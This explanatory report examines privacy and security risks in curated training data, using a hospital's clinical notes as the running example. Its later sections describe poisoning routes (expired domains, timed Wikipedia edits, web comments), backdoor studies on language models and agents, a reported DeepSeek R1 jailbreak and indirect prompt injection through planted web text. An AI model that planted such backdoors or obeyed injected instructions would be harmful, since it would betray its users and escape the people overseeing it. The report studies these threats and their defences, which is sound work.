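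*CoLA* (Choice Leakage Attack; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extends this work to language models and to an attacker who does not need the included records. This attacker tries to infer both training membership and participation.

CoLA relies on the idea that a selection method tends to pick the same records again and again. The attacker divides the data into overlapping groups, called windows, and runs the selection on each. If a record appears in n windows and the method picks it in t of them, its score is

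1 / (1 + e^−(t − n/2))

A record picked in nine of ten windows scores 0.98, and one picked in two of ten scores 0.05. The attacker treats records with high scores as members. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over nine selection methods, on the same scale as before.

| Share of data included | Participation: best older attack | Participation: CoLA | Training membership: best older attack | Training membership: CoLA |
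|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The hospital includes only 2% of its archive, far below the tested range. CoLA was also weakest at detecting participation when the share was smallest.

### Does CoLA detect real participation?

The participation results are hard to explain from the published formulas, which use neither the model's answers nor the outcome of the real selection. Suppose an attacker knows that the hospital's method prefers long, detailed notes. The attacker can predict that the method would pick a certain long note if it were in the archive, but can't tell from this whether the note was there. If the archive and the outside notes were random samples of the same kind of note, the attacker could not tell them apart by rerunning the method on both.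 A result of 0.97 therefore suggests that the attack used additional information about the real pool, or that the two groups differed in some other way.

The results for language models raise the same problem. The attacker does not know the selection method, so they look for typical texts. A program groups similar texts within each window, and the attacker counts how often each text lies near the centre of its group. Li and colleagues report a score above 0.80 for participation on Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, while older attacks scored close to 0.5. On pictures, the same approach beat the older attacks by only about 0.05.

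The program that compares the texts is separate from Pythia, and the scoring formula does not use Pythia's answers. The attack would therefore give the same result for a model trained on completely different texts. It probably detects a difference between the two groups of texts in the test. A simple method that looks only at which words a text contains beat every attack except CoLA, which is further evidence of such a difference. Outside texts that shared too many phrases with the training texts had also been removed from the test data, which could make the groups differ.

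*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that an attack can succeed without looking at the model if members and non-members differ in date or collection method. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks for this directly by repeating the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, and counts only accuracy above that result as evidence of a leak. According to its published formulas, none of the accuracy in CoLA's result for Pythia would count.

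*Data Lineage Inference* is more convincing on this point, although its success rates are lower. Its attacker has the records that the selection method actually picked, which can reveal something about the ones it rejected.

### What the attacker must already have

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker must already have | Planted records needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of public items | The public data, candidate private records and the selection method | No |
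| Which public items the developer picked | The same | No |
| Answers from a model trained on the picked items | The same | Yes |
| The included private records | A mixture of excluded and outside records | No, but they can help |
| Nothing from the real selection (CoLA's formulas) | Candidate records, and in one version the selection method and the share included | No |

All these attacks test records that the attacker already has, and none of them finds an unknown patient's note. This limits the danger for the hospital, because someone who holds a note from its archive already knows that the note was there. The risk is greater when the same record exists in several places. For example, an insurer with a copy of a laboratory report might want to know whether the report was also in an HIV clinic's data.

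The eight developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can read all the included notes, but they would still need copies of the notes they wanted to test. Scores and lists of picked items are easier to protect. Some developers of public datasets publish both so that others can reuse the work, but a hospital that used private notes to pick articles could withhold them. An outsider would then have to plant articles in the public data and query the model.

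### Would a secret rule leak less?

Keeping the selection method and the share of included data secret helps a little. In *Data Lineage Inference*, the attack became less successful when the attacker guessed both incorrectly. Its success rate fell by a relative 5% to 8% when the true share was 20% and the attacker assumed 40%, and by a relative 13% to 19% when the true share was 40% and the attacker assumed 80%.

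An attacker can also estimate the share by planting marked records before the data is collected and counting how many appear in the subset. If 40 of 100 marked records are included, the share is probably about 40%. In the hospital example, the attacker would need access to both the record system and the approved subset.

Keeping the rule secret also prevents reviewers and regulators from judging whether the selection was lawful and sensible. The hospital can show them the rule and restrict access to the random seed.

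### Would a simple rule leak less?

A rule such as "all discharge notes from 2024" avoids the main problem. The hospital chooses whether to include each note based only on its type and date. Adding or removing another patient's note doesn't affect that choice, so the choice reveals nothing about other notes.

The rule does make membership obvious. Anyone who knows a neighbour left the hospital in 2024 also knows the neighbour's discharge note is in the training data. That may be harmless for a general rule, but not for one like "all notes from the HIV clinic".

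The hospital's actual rule, a random draw from the eligible notes, is better in this respect because a neighbour could not tell whether the draw included a particular note. In a small test by Li and colleagues, a model trained on randomly picked pictures treated excluded and outside pictures almost alike, while one trained on pictures selected by an optimised method treated them noticeably differently. Random selection may make the model less accurate.

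Even a rule that sounds simple can keep or remove one record because of another. Removing duplicates, a standard way to reduce memorisation, is an important example. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who has a copy of a record and can add data before the developer removes duplicates. If the developer deletes every copy of a duplicated record, the attacker's planted copy disappears only when the original was there too. The attacker can then infer whether the original was in the data by checking whether the model learned the planted copy.

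On CIFAR-10, planting one copy per target let the attacker detect 98.0% of the targets at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary attack without planting. The detection rate fell to 40.9% when the developer kept only one copy of each duplicate. When the developer also removed near-duplicates, the attacker raised the rate to 90.4% by planting eight carefully varied copies.

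Debenedetti and colleagues found that keeping the deduplication method secret is also a poor defence. An attacker can plant a single exact copy without knowing the method, and small random changes to the similarity threshold would not stop the attack that uses varied copies. They also describe a version of the attack for text that could reveal an unknown detail, such as the medical condition on a form whose other wording the attacker knows. This is closer to a real disclosure than confirming that a known note was present.

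Differential privacy during training does not fix the leak if the developer removes duplicates first. Its guarantee assumes that adding or removing one record changes the training data by only that record, but with deduplication, one original record can affect whether several others are kept. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates, because repeated data leaks much more.

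The hospital could reduce this risk by removing duplicates only within each patient's notes, where doctors are likely to have copied text forward. One patient's notes would then never affect whether another patient's notes stayed in the subset. Passages shared between patients would remain, and the hospital would have to remove standard template text with a fixed list that does not depend on the notes in the pool.

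## Do access lists on data carry over to the model?

Access lists on data do not carry over to a model trained on that data. An access list controls who can open a file, but the model is a separate object with its own users. Unless the model has its own access restrictions, anyone who can query it may reach information from every subset used in its training.

### Two departments, one model

Suppose the hospital group builds a second model to answer staff questions about patients, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 notes from its sexual health clinic and 20,000 from its orthopaedic department. Neither department may read the other's notes, and the file store enforces this perfectly.

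The separation is lost at the first training step. If the training program takes one note from each department, it changes the parameters θ like this:

θ_new = θ − (η/2) × [g(clinic note) + g(orthopaedic note)]

Here g is the direction in which the error on a note grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The program adds the two contributions and keeps only the total. After thousands of steps, almost every parameter depends on both departments' notes, and software cannot match a parameter to an access list. Because models memorise parts of their training data, an orthopaedic nurse who types a patient's name and date of birth might get back an HIV diagnosis that only clinic staff are allowed to read.

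Telling the model to keep the departments apart is not enough. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), mostly from Oracle, tested using instructions to control access and found them ineffective. Users can also override such instructions with their prompts.

A shared model is safe only if its access list contains just the people who may read all its training data. For k datasets with access lists A₁ to A_k, that means:

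model users = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_k

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind, under which a system may use content only if every user in the interaction has permission to see it. With this rule, nobody in the hospital could use the assistant, because nobody is on both departments' lists. Microsoft has deployed the approach in Copilot Tuning, a product that adapts its own assistant to an organisation's data.

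Later changes to the data don't carry over either. According to a notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot Tuning trains on a snapshot that does not update itself, and an organisation must retrain the model when the source documents change. If the clinic deletes a note the day after training, the model may still contain it.

### Counting the combinations

The hospital could instead train a separate model for each set of departments whose records a user may read. Each department is either in a set or out of it, so k departments give 2^k − 1 non-empty sets.

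| Departments | Models, one per combination | Modules, one per department |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 40 |

The amount of training grows even faster than the number of models, because each department's notes appear in half of all the sets. With ten departments, each department's notes would go into 512 models, so the hospital would process 5,120 datasets, counting repeats, instead of ten.

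These figures are upper limits. A hospital with 3,000 staff cannot need more than 3,000 combinations, and most staff probably share one of a few dozen. Jayaraman and colleagues also expect real organisations to need far fewer than the maximum. Training a separate model for each combination is practical when there are three or four, and it gives the clearest separation because each model trains only on notes its users may read.

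Copied text can still carry facts between departments, for example when a doctor pastes a clinic letter into an orthopaedic note. None of the remedies below prevents this, because they all rely on each note's department label.

### An adapter for each department

Adapters make separation cheaper, since the hospital can train one for each department and leave the supplier's parameters unchanged. With a LoRA adapter, a large grid of parameters W becomes

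W + B × A

where B and A are two narrow grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B and A with a width of 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. The clinic's notes change only the clinic's B and A.

Jayaraman and colleagues set a formal standard for enforcing access, based on *security domains*, which are sets of records that require the same credentials. A system meets the standard if every answer uses only parameters trained on domains the user may access, plus parameters that belong to no domain. Software outside the model checks the user's identity and selects the adapter, so a prompt cannot change the selection.

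To check a working system, an auditor poses as two users with access to different domains and sends both sets of queries about the first user's domain. Jayaraman and colleagues propose two measures:

- The *utility gap index* is the average difference in answer quality between the permitted adapter and another domain's adapter. A large gap suggests that the second user cannot draw on the first user's data.
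- The *domain distinguishability index* uses membership inference. With one domain's adapter switched on, the auditor tries to tell that domain's training records from another domain's. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on five public datasets, each divided into three to ten domains. When each user had access to one domain, distinguishability scores averaged between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets. On the fifth, a set of medical research questions, they ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 depending on the attack and the model. The utility gap on that dataset was close to zero because the researchers had created its domains by automatically grouping similar questions. Two hospital wards with similar patients might give the same result even if the software always chose the right adapter.

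Users with access to two domains are harder to serve. The researchers compared three methods, and the table shows the utility gap for exact answers from the larger model.

| Method | How it combines two domains | Gap, short factual questions | Gap, graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their outputs | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Merge | Combines the two trained adapters into one | 0.18 | 0.05 |
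| Union | Trains a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Union works best but again requires 2^k − 1 training runs. The other two methods need only one run per domain, but the adapters interfere with each other and the answers get worse. Jayaraman and colleagues say that their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of domains and don't support deep hierarchies with overlapping access.

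The gap can also be low when access control works. The researchers suggest that a gap above 0.2 in exact answers is enough to conclude that access control works. Activate scored only 0.09 on the science questions, although it used the correct adapters, because permitted users were getting poor answers too. They therefore prefer the distinguishability index, which stayed high.

That index can miss a small leak, however. Suppose somebody mislabels 1% of the clinic's notes, and these 200 notes enter the orthopaedic adapter's training. An auditor who could otherwise separate the two departments perfectly would now mistake those notes for orthopaedic ones. The score would fall only to

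0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

even though 200 clinic notes were exposed. A hospital should also test individual notes that must not be in a given adapter.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) use the same index in *PermDoRA* but interpret it the opposite way, treating 0.5 as the private result. A high score means that an adapter fits its own domain's records unusually well, which is good evidence that the domains are separate, but also that anyone allowed to query the adapter can tell which records trained it. The merged adapters scored about 0.61, and the researchers say that their system does not provide strict isolation. They also tested whether a more careful way of averaging adapters would reduce interference, and found almost no difference from ordinary averaging.

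A merged adapter contains information from both departments, so only people allowed to read both sets of notes should be able to use it. A server may keep a recently used adapter in memory to save time. If the server then uses the merged adapter for a nurse who is allowed to read only orthopaedic notes, the separation fails even though each adapter was trained correctly.

Other systems choose adapters in more elaborate ways, which creates more ways for data to leak. *AC-LoRA* selects them by the user's permissions and by how closely the query resembles the documents each adapter was trained on. For that comparison, it stores a numerical summary of the documents, which needs the same protection as the documents. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each group of users a secret key and trains a small router to send requests with that key to the right adapter. Anyone who steals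 the key gets the group's access, and a trained router can make mistakes that a fixed list of users and adapters would not.

### FlexOlmo's independently trained experts

Small adapters may not have enough capacity for a lot of new knowledge. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, uses larger modules. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a *router* chooses which experts process each token.

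Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo lets each data owner train an expert without sharing any data:

1. The researchers train a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's expert blocks and trains the copy on private data. The public expert and all the shared layers stay fixed, so every new expert learns to work with the same public model.
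3. The owner also trains a list of numbers, rᵢ, that represents the kind of text the expert handles. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
4. The researchers put the experts together and stack their lists to form the router. For a token x, the router favours experts with a high value of rᵢ · x, which measures how well the token matches each expert's text.

An operator can leave out a dataset by deleting its expert and its list. The data changed no other part of the basic system, so deleting them removes the data's influence completely. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The hospital could likewise turn off the clinic's expert for each request from an orthopaedic nurse.

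An optional step slightly weakens this guarantee. Owners can choose public documents that resemble their private data, and the researchers then use those documents to adjust the whole router. Because the choice depends on private data, it can leak information about that data. Its effect on the other experts' lists also remains after an owner withdraws.

The full system combined the public expert with seven others, for subjects such as mathematics, code and news. It had 37 billion parameters and used about 20 billion of them for each token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. Without the optional router step, it scored 51.3.

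Separation reduced performance somewhat. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, using about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract an owner's data from the shared expert. For each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was 90% similar to the original.

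| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics model alone | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The lower rate for the combined model may not protect an owner who hands over an expert, because the recipient can run that expert without the others. The researchers chose the mathematics data because it was the smallest dataset and they had trained on it three times, so they regard these rates as a likely upper limit for their data. Rates could be higher for hospital notes, because the notes repeat names and diagnoses and an attacker may know much of the text. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

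### Better performance, weaker separation

Work since FlexOlmo has made the modules smaller or more capable. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six FlexOlmo experts into adapters of different sizes. The resulting model has 10.75 billion parameters and scored 47.18, compared with 45.46 for the full-sized version, which has 33.27 billion. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the adapters' sizes using scores from the same benchmarks.

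Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. FlexOlmo's fixed shared layers became a problem there. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 when the shared layers were fixed and 46.4 when the researchers let some of them change. They therefore allowed experts to change shared layers and averaged the different versions afterwards:

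shared layers = (version 1 + version 2 + … + version k) / k

They then trained the router on examples from every domain. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 they got by retraining one model on everything.

This design is worse for access control. If the hospital used it and then switched off the clinic's expert, traces of the clinic's notes would remain in the averaged layers and the router. The hospital could recalculate the average without the clinic and retrain the router, but it would need to do this for each combination of departments, which again means up to 2^k − 1 versions.

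A third approach trains the modules and the shared model at the same time. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call their method GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, whose output is

output = core(h) + m₁ × E₁(h) + m₂ × E₂(h) + … + m_k × E_k(h)

where h is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the user may access that subject and 0 if not. An access list thus becomes a row of ones and zeros. With four restricted subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible settings, including the core alone.

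The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a subject's module switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one that had never trained on it. Fine-tuning on 512 text sequences about the missing subject restored little more of the ability than it did in models trained on filtered data. Switching on several modules together did not harm performance, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together generally did.

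GRAM also worked better than filtering or LoRA adapters when labels were missing, a likely problem in a hospital archive. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data and measured how much ordinary training would produce the same performance on a switched-off subject. A lower figure means better removal. It was 60% of the full training run for GRAM and 85% for each of the other two methods.

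These results concern broad abilities, but the hospital needs to protect individual facts. In the main experiment, restricted data also updated the shared core about half the time. A patient's diagnosis could therefore end up in the core, which every user can query, even if the model became much worse at clinic work overall. FlexOlmo is safer for confidential notes because its shared layers stay fixed.

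*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge and general ability are too entangled in a model's parameters to separate without damaging the model. FlexOlmo is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because it performs well with separate modules. The paper proposes keeping one shared model and steering its internal calculations towards answers that suit the user's permissions. Steering needs no further training, but the clinic's notes remain in the shared parameters, and their protection depends on the steering working for every prompt.

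### Checking permission at each request

The hospital can also keep restricted notes out of training and let the assistant look them up. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt. To enforce permissions, the software identifies the user, checks which departments' notes that person may read, and searches only those. The hospital then needs no extra models or modules for its ten departments, and a change in someone's rights can take effect at the next request.

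The order in which the software ranks notes and checks permissions matters. Suppose nine of the ten notes most relevant to an orthopaedic nurse's question belong to the clinic. If the software picks those ten and then removes the forbidden ones, the nurse gets a single note and may infer from the short list that the clinic has treated the patient. Removing forbidden notes before ranking gives the nurse the ten most relevant orthopaedic notes instead. Some systems also follow links between records, such as from a patient to a prescription to the clinic that issued it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every link.

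Retrieval relies on correct document permissions. If someone saves a clinic note in a folder open to all staff, the mistake may be harmless while nobody knows where to look, but the assistant can find the note for anyone who asks a related question. Search systems may also keep their own copy of the permissions. If that copy updates only at night, a nurse who loses access to documents in the morning can still retrieve them until then.

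A shared cache can bypass the check. Suppose a clinic doctor asks which drugs a patient takes, and the software stores the answer to save computation. When a nurse asks the same question, the software might return the stored answer without searching any documents. It should reuse an answer only after checking that the new user is allowed to read every document used to produce it. The same applies to conversation histories and to chats with several participants. In those chats, Bhatt and colleagues' rule would allow only documents that everyone present is allowed to read.

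Documents that a user is permitted to see can together reveal a restricted fact. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can infer sensitive information from harmless-looking fragments in different documents. It recommends filtering out sensitive details and checking permissions again just before the text reaches the model. The second check would catch a document whose permissions had changed, but it would not stop the model from working out a diagnosis from a list of drugs and appointment dates that a nurse was allowed to see.

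Permission checks on retrieval don't affect what the model learned in training. If the hospital had fine-tuned the assistant on both departments' notes, the assistant might still reveal the HIV diagnosis to the nurse without retrieving any notes. To prevent this, the hospital would have to fine-tune the assistant only on material that all its users may read, and leave the clinic's notes to retrieval.

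## How much poisoned data does it keep out?

A curated subset keeps out nearly all poisoned data if it excludes the sources an attacker can write to. If the subset is smaller but still includes those sources, it keeps poisoned data in proportion to its size, which may still be enough to create a backdoor.

### How poison gets in from outside

An attacker with no account at an organisation can still poison its training data by changing something that the organisation later collects.

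| Route | What the attacker does | What blocks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Publishes pages, or comments on other people's pages | Approving sources in advance | An approved site may accept comments from strangers |
| Expired domains | Buys a lapsed web address that a dataset links to | A frozen copy, or fingerprints of the content | Maintainers may compute the fingerprints too late |
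| Editable reference sites | Makes a false edit just before a scheduled copy | A waiting period before approval | A frozen copy preserves the false edit |
| Public code | Uploads files to a code-sharing site | Approving particular projects and versions | A reviewer may miss a few lines among thousands of files |
| Storage | Alters files after the organisation has collected them | Limited write access, and a fingerprint check before training | The attacker may be someone with write access |

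The hospital's own notes are less exposed to poisoning than web data, although a referral letter from an outside clinic, like a public comment, is written by a stranger. Poisoning through the web would matter more if the hospital added public medical articles to its subset.

The joint guide from NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) recommends storing data in a signed database that accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite old ones. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and look for changes.

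### Split-view poisoning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attacks on expired domains and scheduled copies. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and then studied the damage. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a real dataset.

Many large image datasets, like LAION-400M, contain links and captions but not the images. *Split-view poisoning* exploits the difference between the image the maintainers saw and the one a user downloads later. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are stored in the dataset.

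An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year by buying the expired domains with the lowest price per image. New datasets can also be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They allowed the attacker a budget of $1,000 because the attack needs images with suitable captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of tests.

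They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain in an older dataset had changed hands and was serving different images, but these were advertisements from a company that buys unused domains.

### What has changed since 2023

Maintainers of six of the datasets now publish a fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download program can check images against them. Turning on this check blocks split-view poisoning. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include fingerprints.

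Fingerprint checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. In 2023 the researchers checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, most of them probably harmless. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

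A frozen copy avoids this loss because nobody has to download the images again. Dataset maintainers often cannot distribute one because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, but an organisation that trains its own model can usually keep one for internal use. It should make the copy or compute the fingerprints when it first collects the data, since a domain can change hands before anyone publishes the list.

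### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia's volunteers remove many false edits within minutes, but developers usually train on scheduled copies of the site. *Frontrunning poisoning* means making a false edit just before the site is copied, so that it enters the dataset before anyone removes it.

When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, its software copied the site on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in numerical order over nearly a day. Using earlier copies, the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. About 32% of the corrections they studied came more than an hour after the false edit, which would often give an attacker enough time to get the edit copied.

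The joint guide cites the resulting estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable, and an attacker could poison an estimated 25.3% of the most vulnerable one. The researchers made no edits. Their figures leave out the effect of account bans and limits on editing speed, which would make poisoning on this scale unlikely.

Fingerprints do not help here, because the false edit is part of the official copy and every download matches it. Random timing and delays work better. The researchers calculated that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, provided the attacker did not keep restoring deleted edits. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections made in that time. Editors would by then have caught about 90% of the false edits they eventually remove,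 compared with 50% after five minutes.

A developer could get much of this benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing two successive copies and dropping passages that editors removed between them. NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise using only copies that a trusted party has verified.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is a small part of most pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comments, which let an attacker add text to many websites without owning any of them.

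They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the software that had prepared an open training dataset called Dolma 3. The poisoned text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

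0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, or more if some sites required accounts or deleted the comments.

The same researchers found that advertisements would not work for poisoning, because the raw pages that Common Crawl stores don't include their text. An approved list of sources should therefore specify which parts of a page to keep. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

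### Did public code poison DeepSeek R1?

In one widely repeated claim about a real attack, the poisoned data allegedly came from public code. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a short prompt made R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ignore its safety rules. Pliny had earlier published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the prompt referred to Pliny's work. Because the prompt worked without an internet connection, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

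Their post is evidence that the prompt worked, but not of why. They did not inspect DeepSeek's training data, estimate how many poisoned documents it contained, or compare R1 with a model trained without those documents, and the post includes no statement from DeepSeek. R1 might have learned about Pliny from social media, or it might have been easy to jailbreak with many different prompts. Poisoning is a plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

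A similar case gives reason for caution. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny also got past the safety rules of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said this attack used the model's search tool to find text planted on the web. A security researcher classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while answering, so a curated training set would not stop it.

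Later accounts leave out this uncertainty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and cite only the original post.

### Are 250 documents enough?

Controlled experiments give better evidence of how much poisoned data an attack needs. In the largest, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more data for the larger models.

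The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of data for its size. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share of poisoned data differed by a factor of more than 20.

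Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean data they train on. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%.

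Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The hospital's 200,000 notes might therefore not protect it, even if they outnumber the poisoned ones.

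### Why 250 is not a safety threshold

The experiment included no tests between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so even for this backdoor the minimum could be anywhere in that range, and a reviewer cannot assume that 249 are harmless. Other attacks may need fewer. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to give chosen words a negative meaning.

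Attackers may need much more poisoned data to instil more complex behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model as an agent. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command.

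With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a run with the largest model. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the average success rate for that model was 10.5% with a rare trigger and 92.7% with one that could occur in ordinary requests.

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share fully predicts these results. The table shows the results for 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger.

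| Model size | Poisoned share of training data | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs elsewhere in the study. The irregular pattern may therefore be due to chance.

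The effect of clean data also varies. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model that was instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists produced without the German instruction or the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and never to prompts that did not.

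Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the hidden behaviour is tied to the task or to the name. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so the model links the behaviour to the name. OWASP and the joint guide advise outnumbering poisoned data with clean data, which could therefore backfire in some cases.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another test, Clarke and colleagues used obsolete bird names as the poison, and the model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It did so in 77.3% of answers to prompts with the trigger when there were 600 poisoned examples, and in 7.7% when there were 100 and the total number of examples was the same.

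### What a smaller dataset removes

As in the earlier example of 100 poisoned notes, a random draw lowers the number of poisoned documents but not their share. Suppose a pool of 1 billion documents contains 5,000 poisoned ones:

| Data kept | Total documents | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 billion | 5,000 | 0.0005% |
| A random tenth | 100 million | About 500 | 0.0005% |
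| A random hundredth | 10 million | About 50 | 0.0005% |

If the number of poisoned documents determines success, the random tenth gives little protection against the gibberish backdoor, because the attack worked with 500 poisoned documents at every model size. The random hundredth contains fewer than 100, the number with which the attack failed. But to cut the data to a hundredth, the developer must discard 990 million documents, of which only 4,950 are poisoned.

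An attacker can also compensate for random selection by planting more poisoned documents, which takes more work but no new technique. Getting 250 of them into a random 1% subset requires about 25,000 in the pool. An attacker planting them through comments would have to try about 19 million random pages instead of 190,000.

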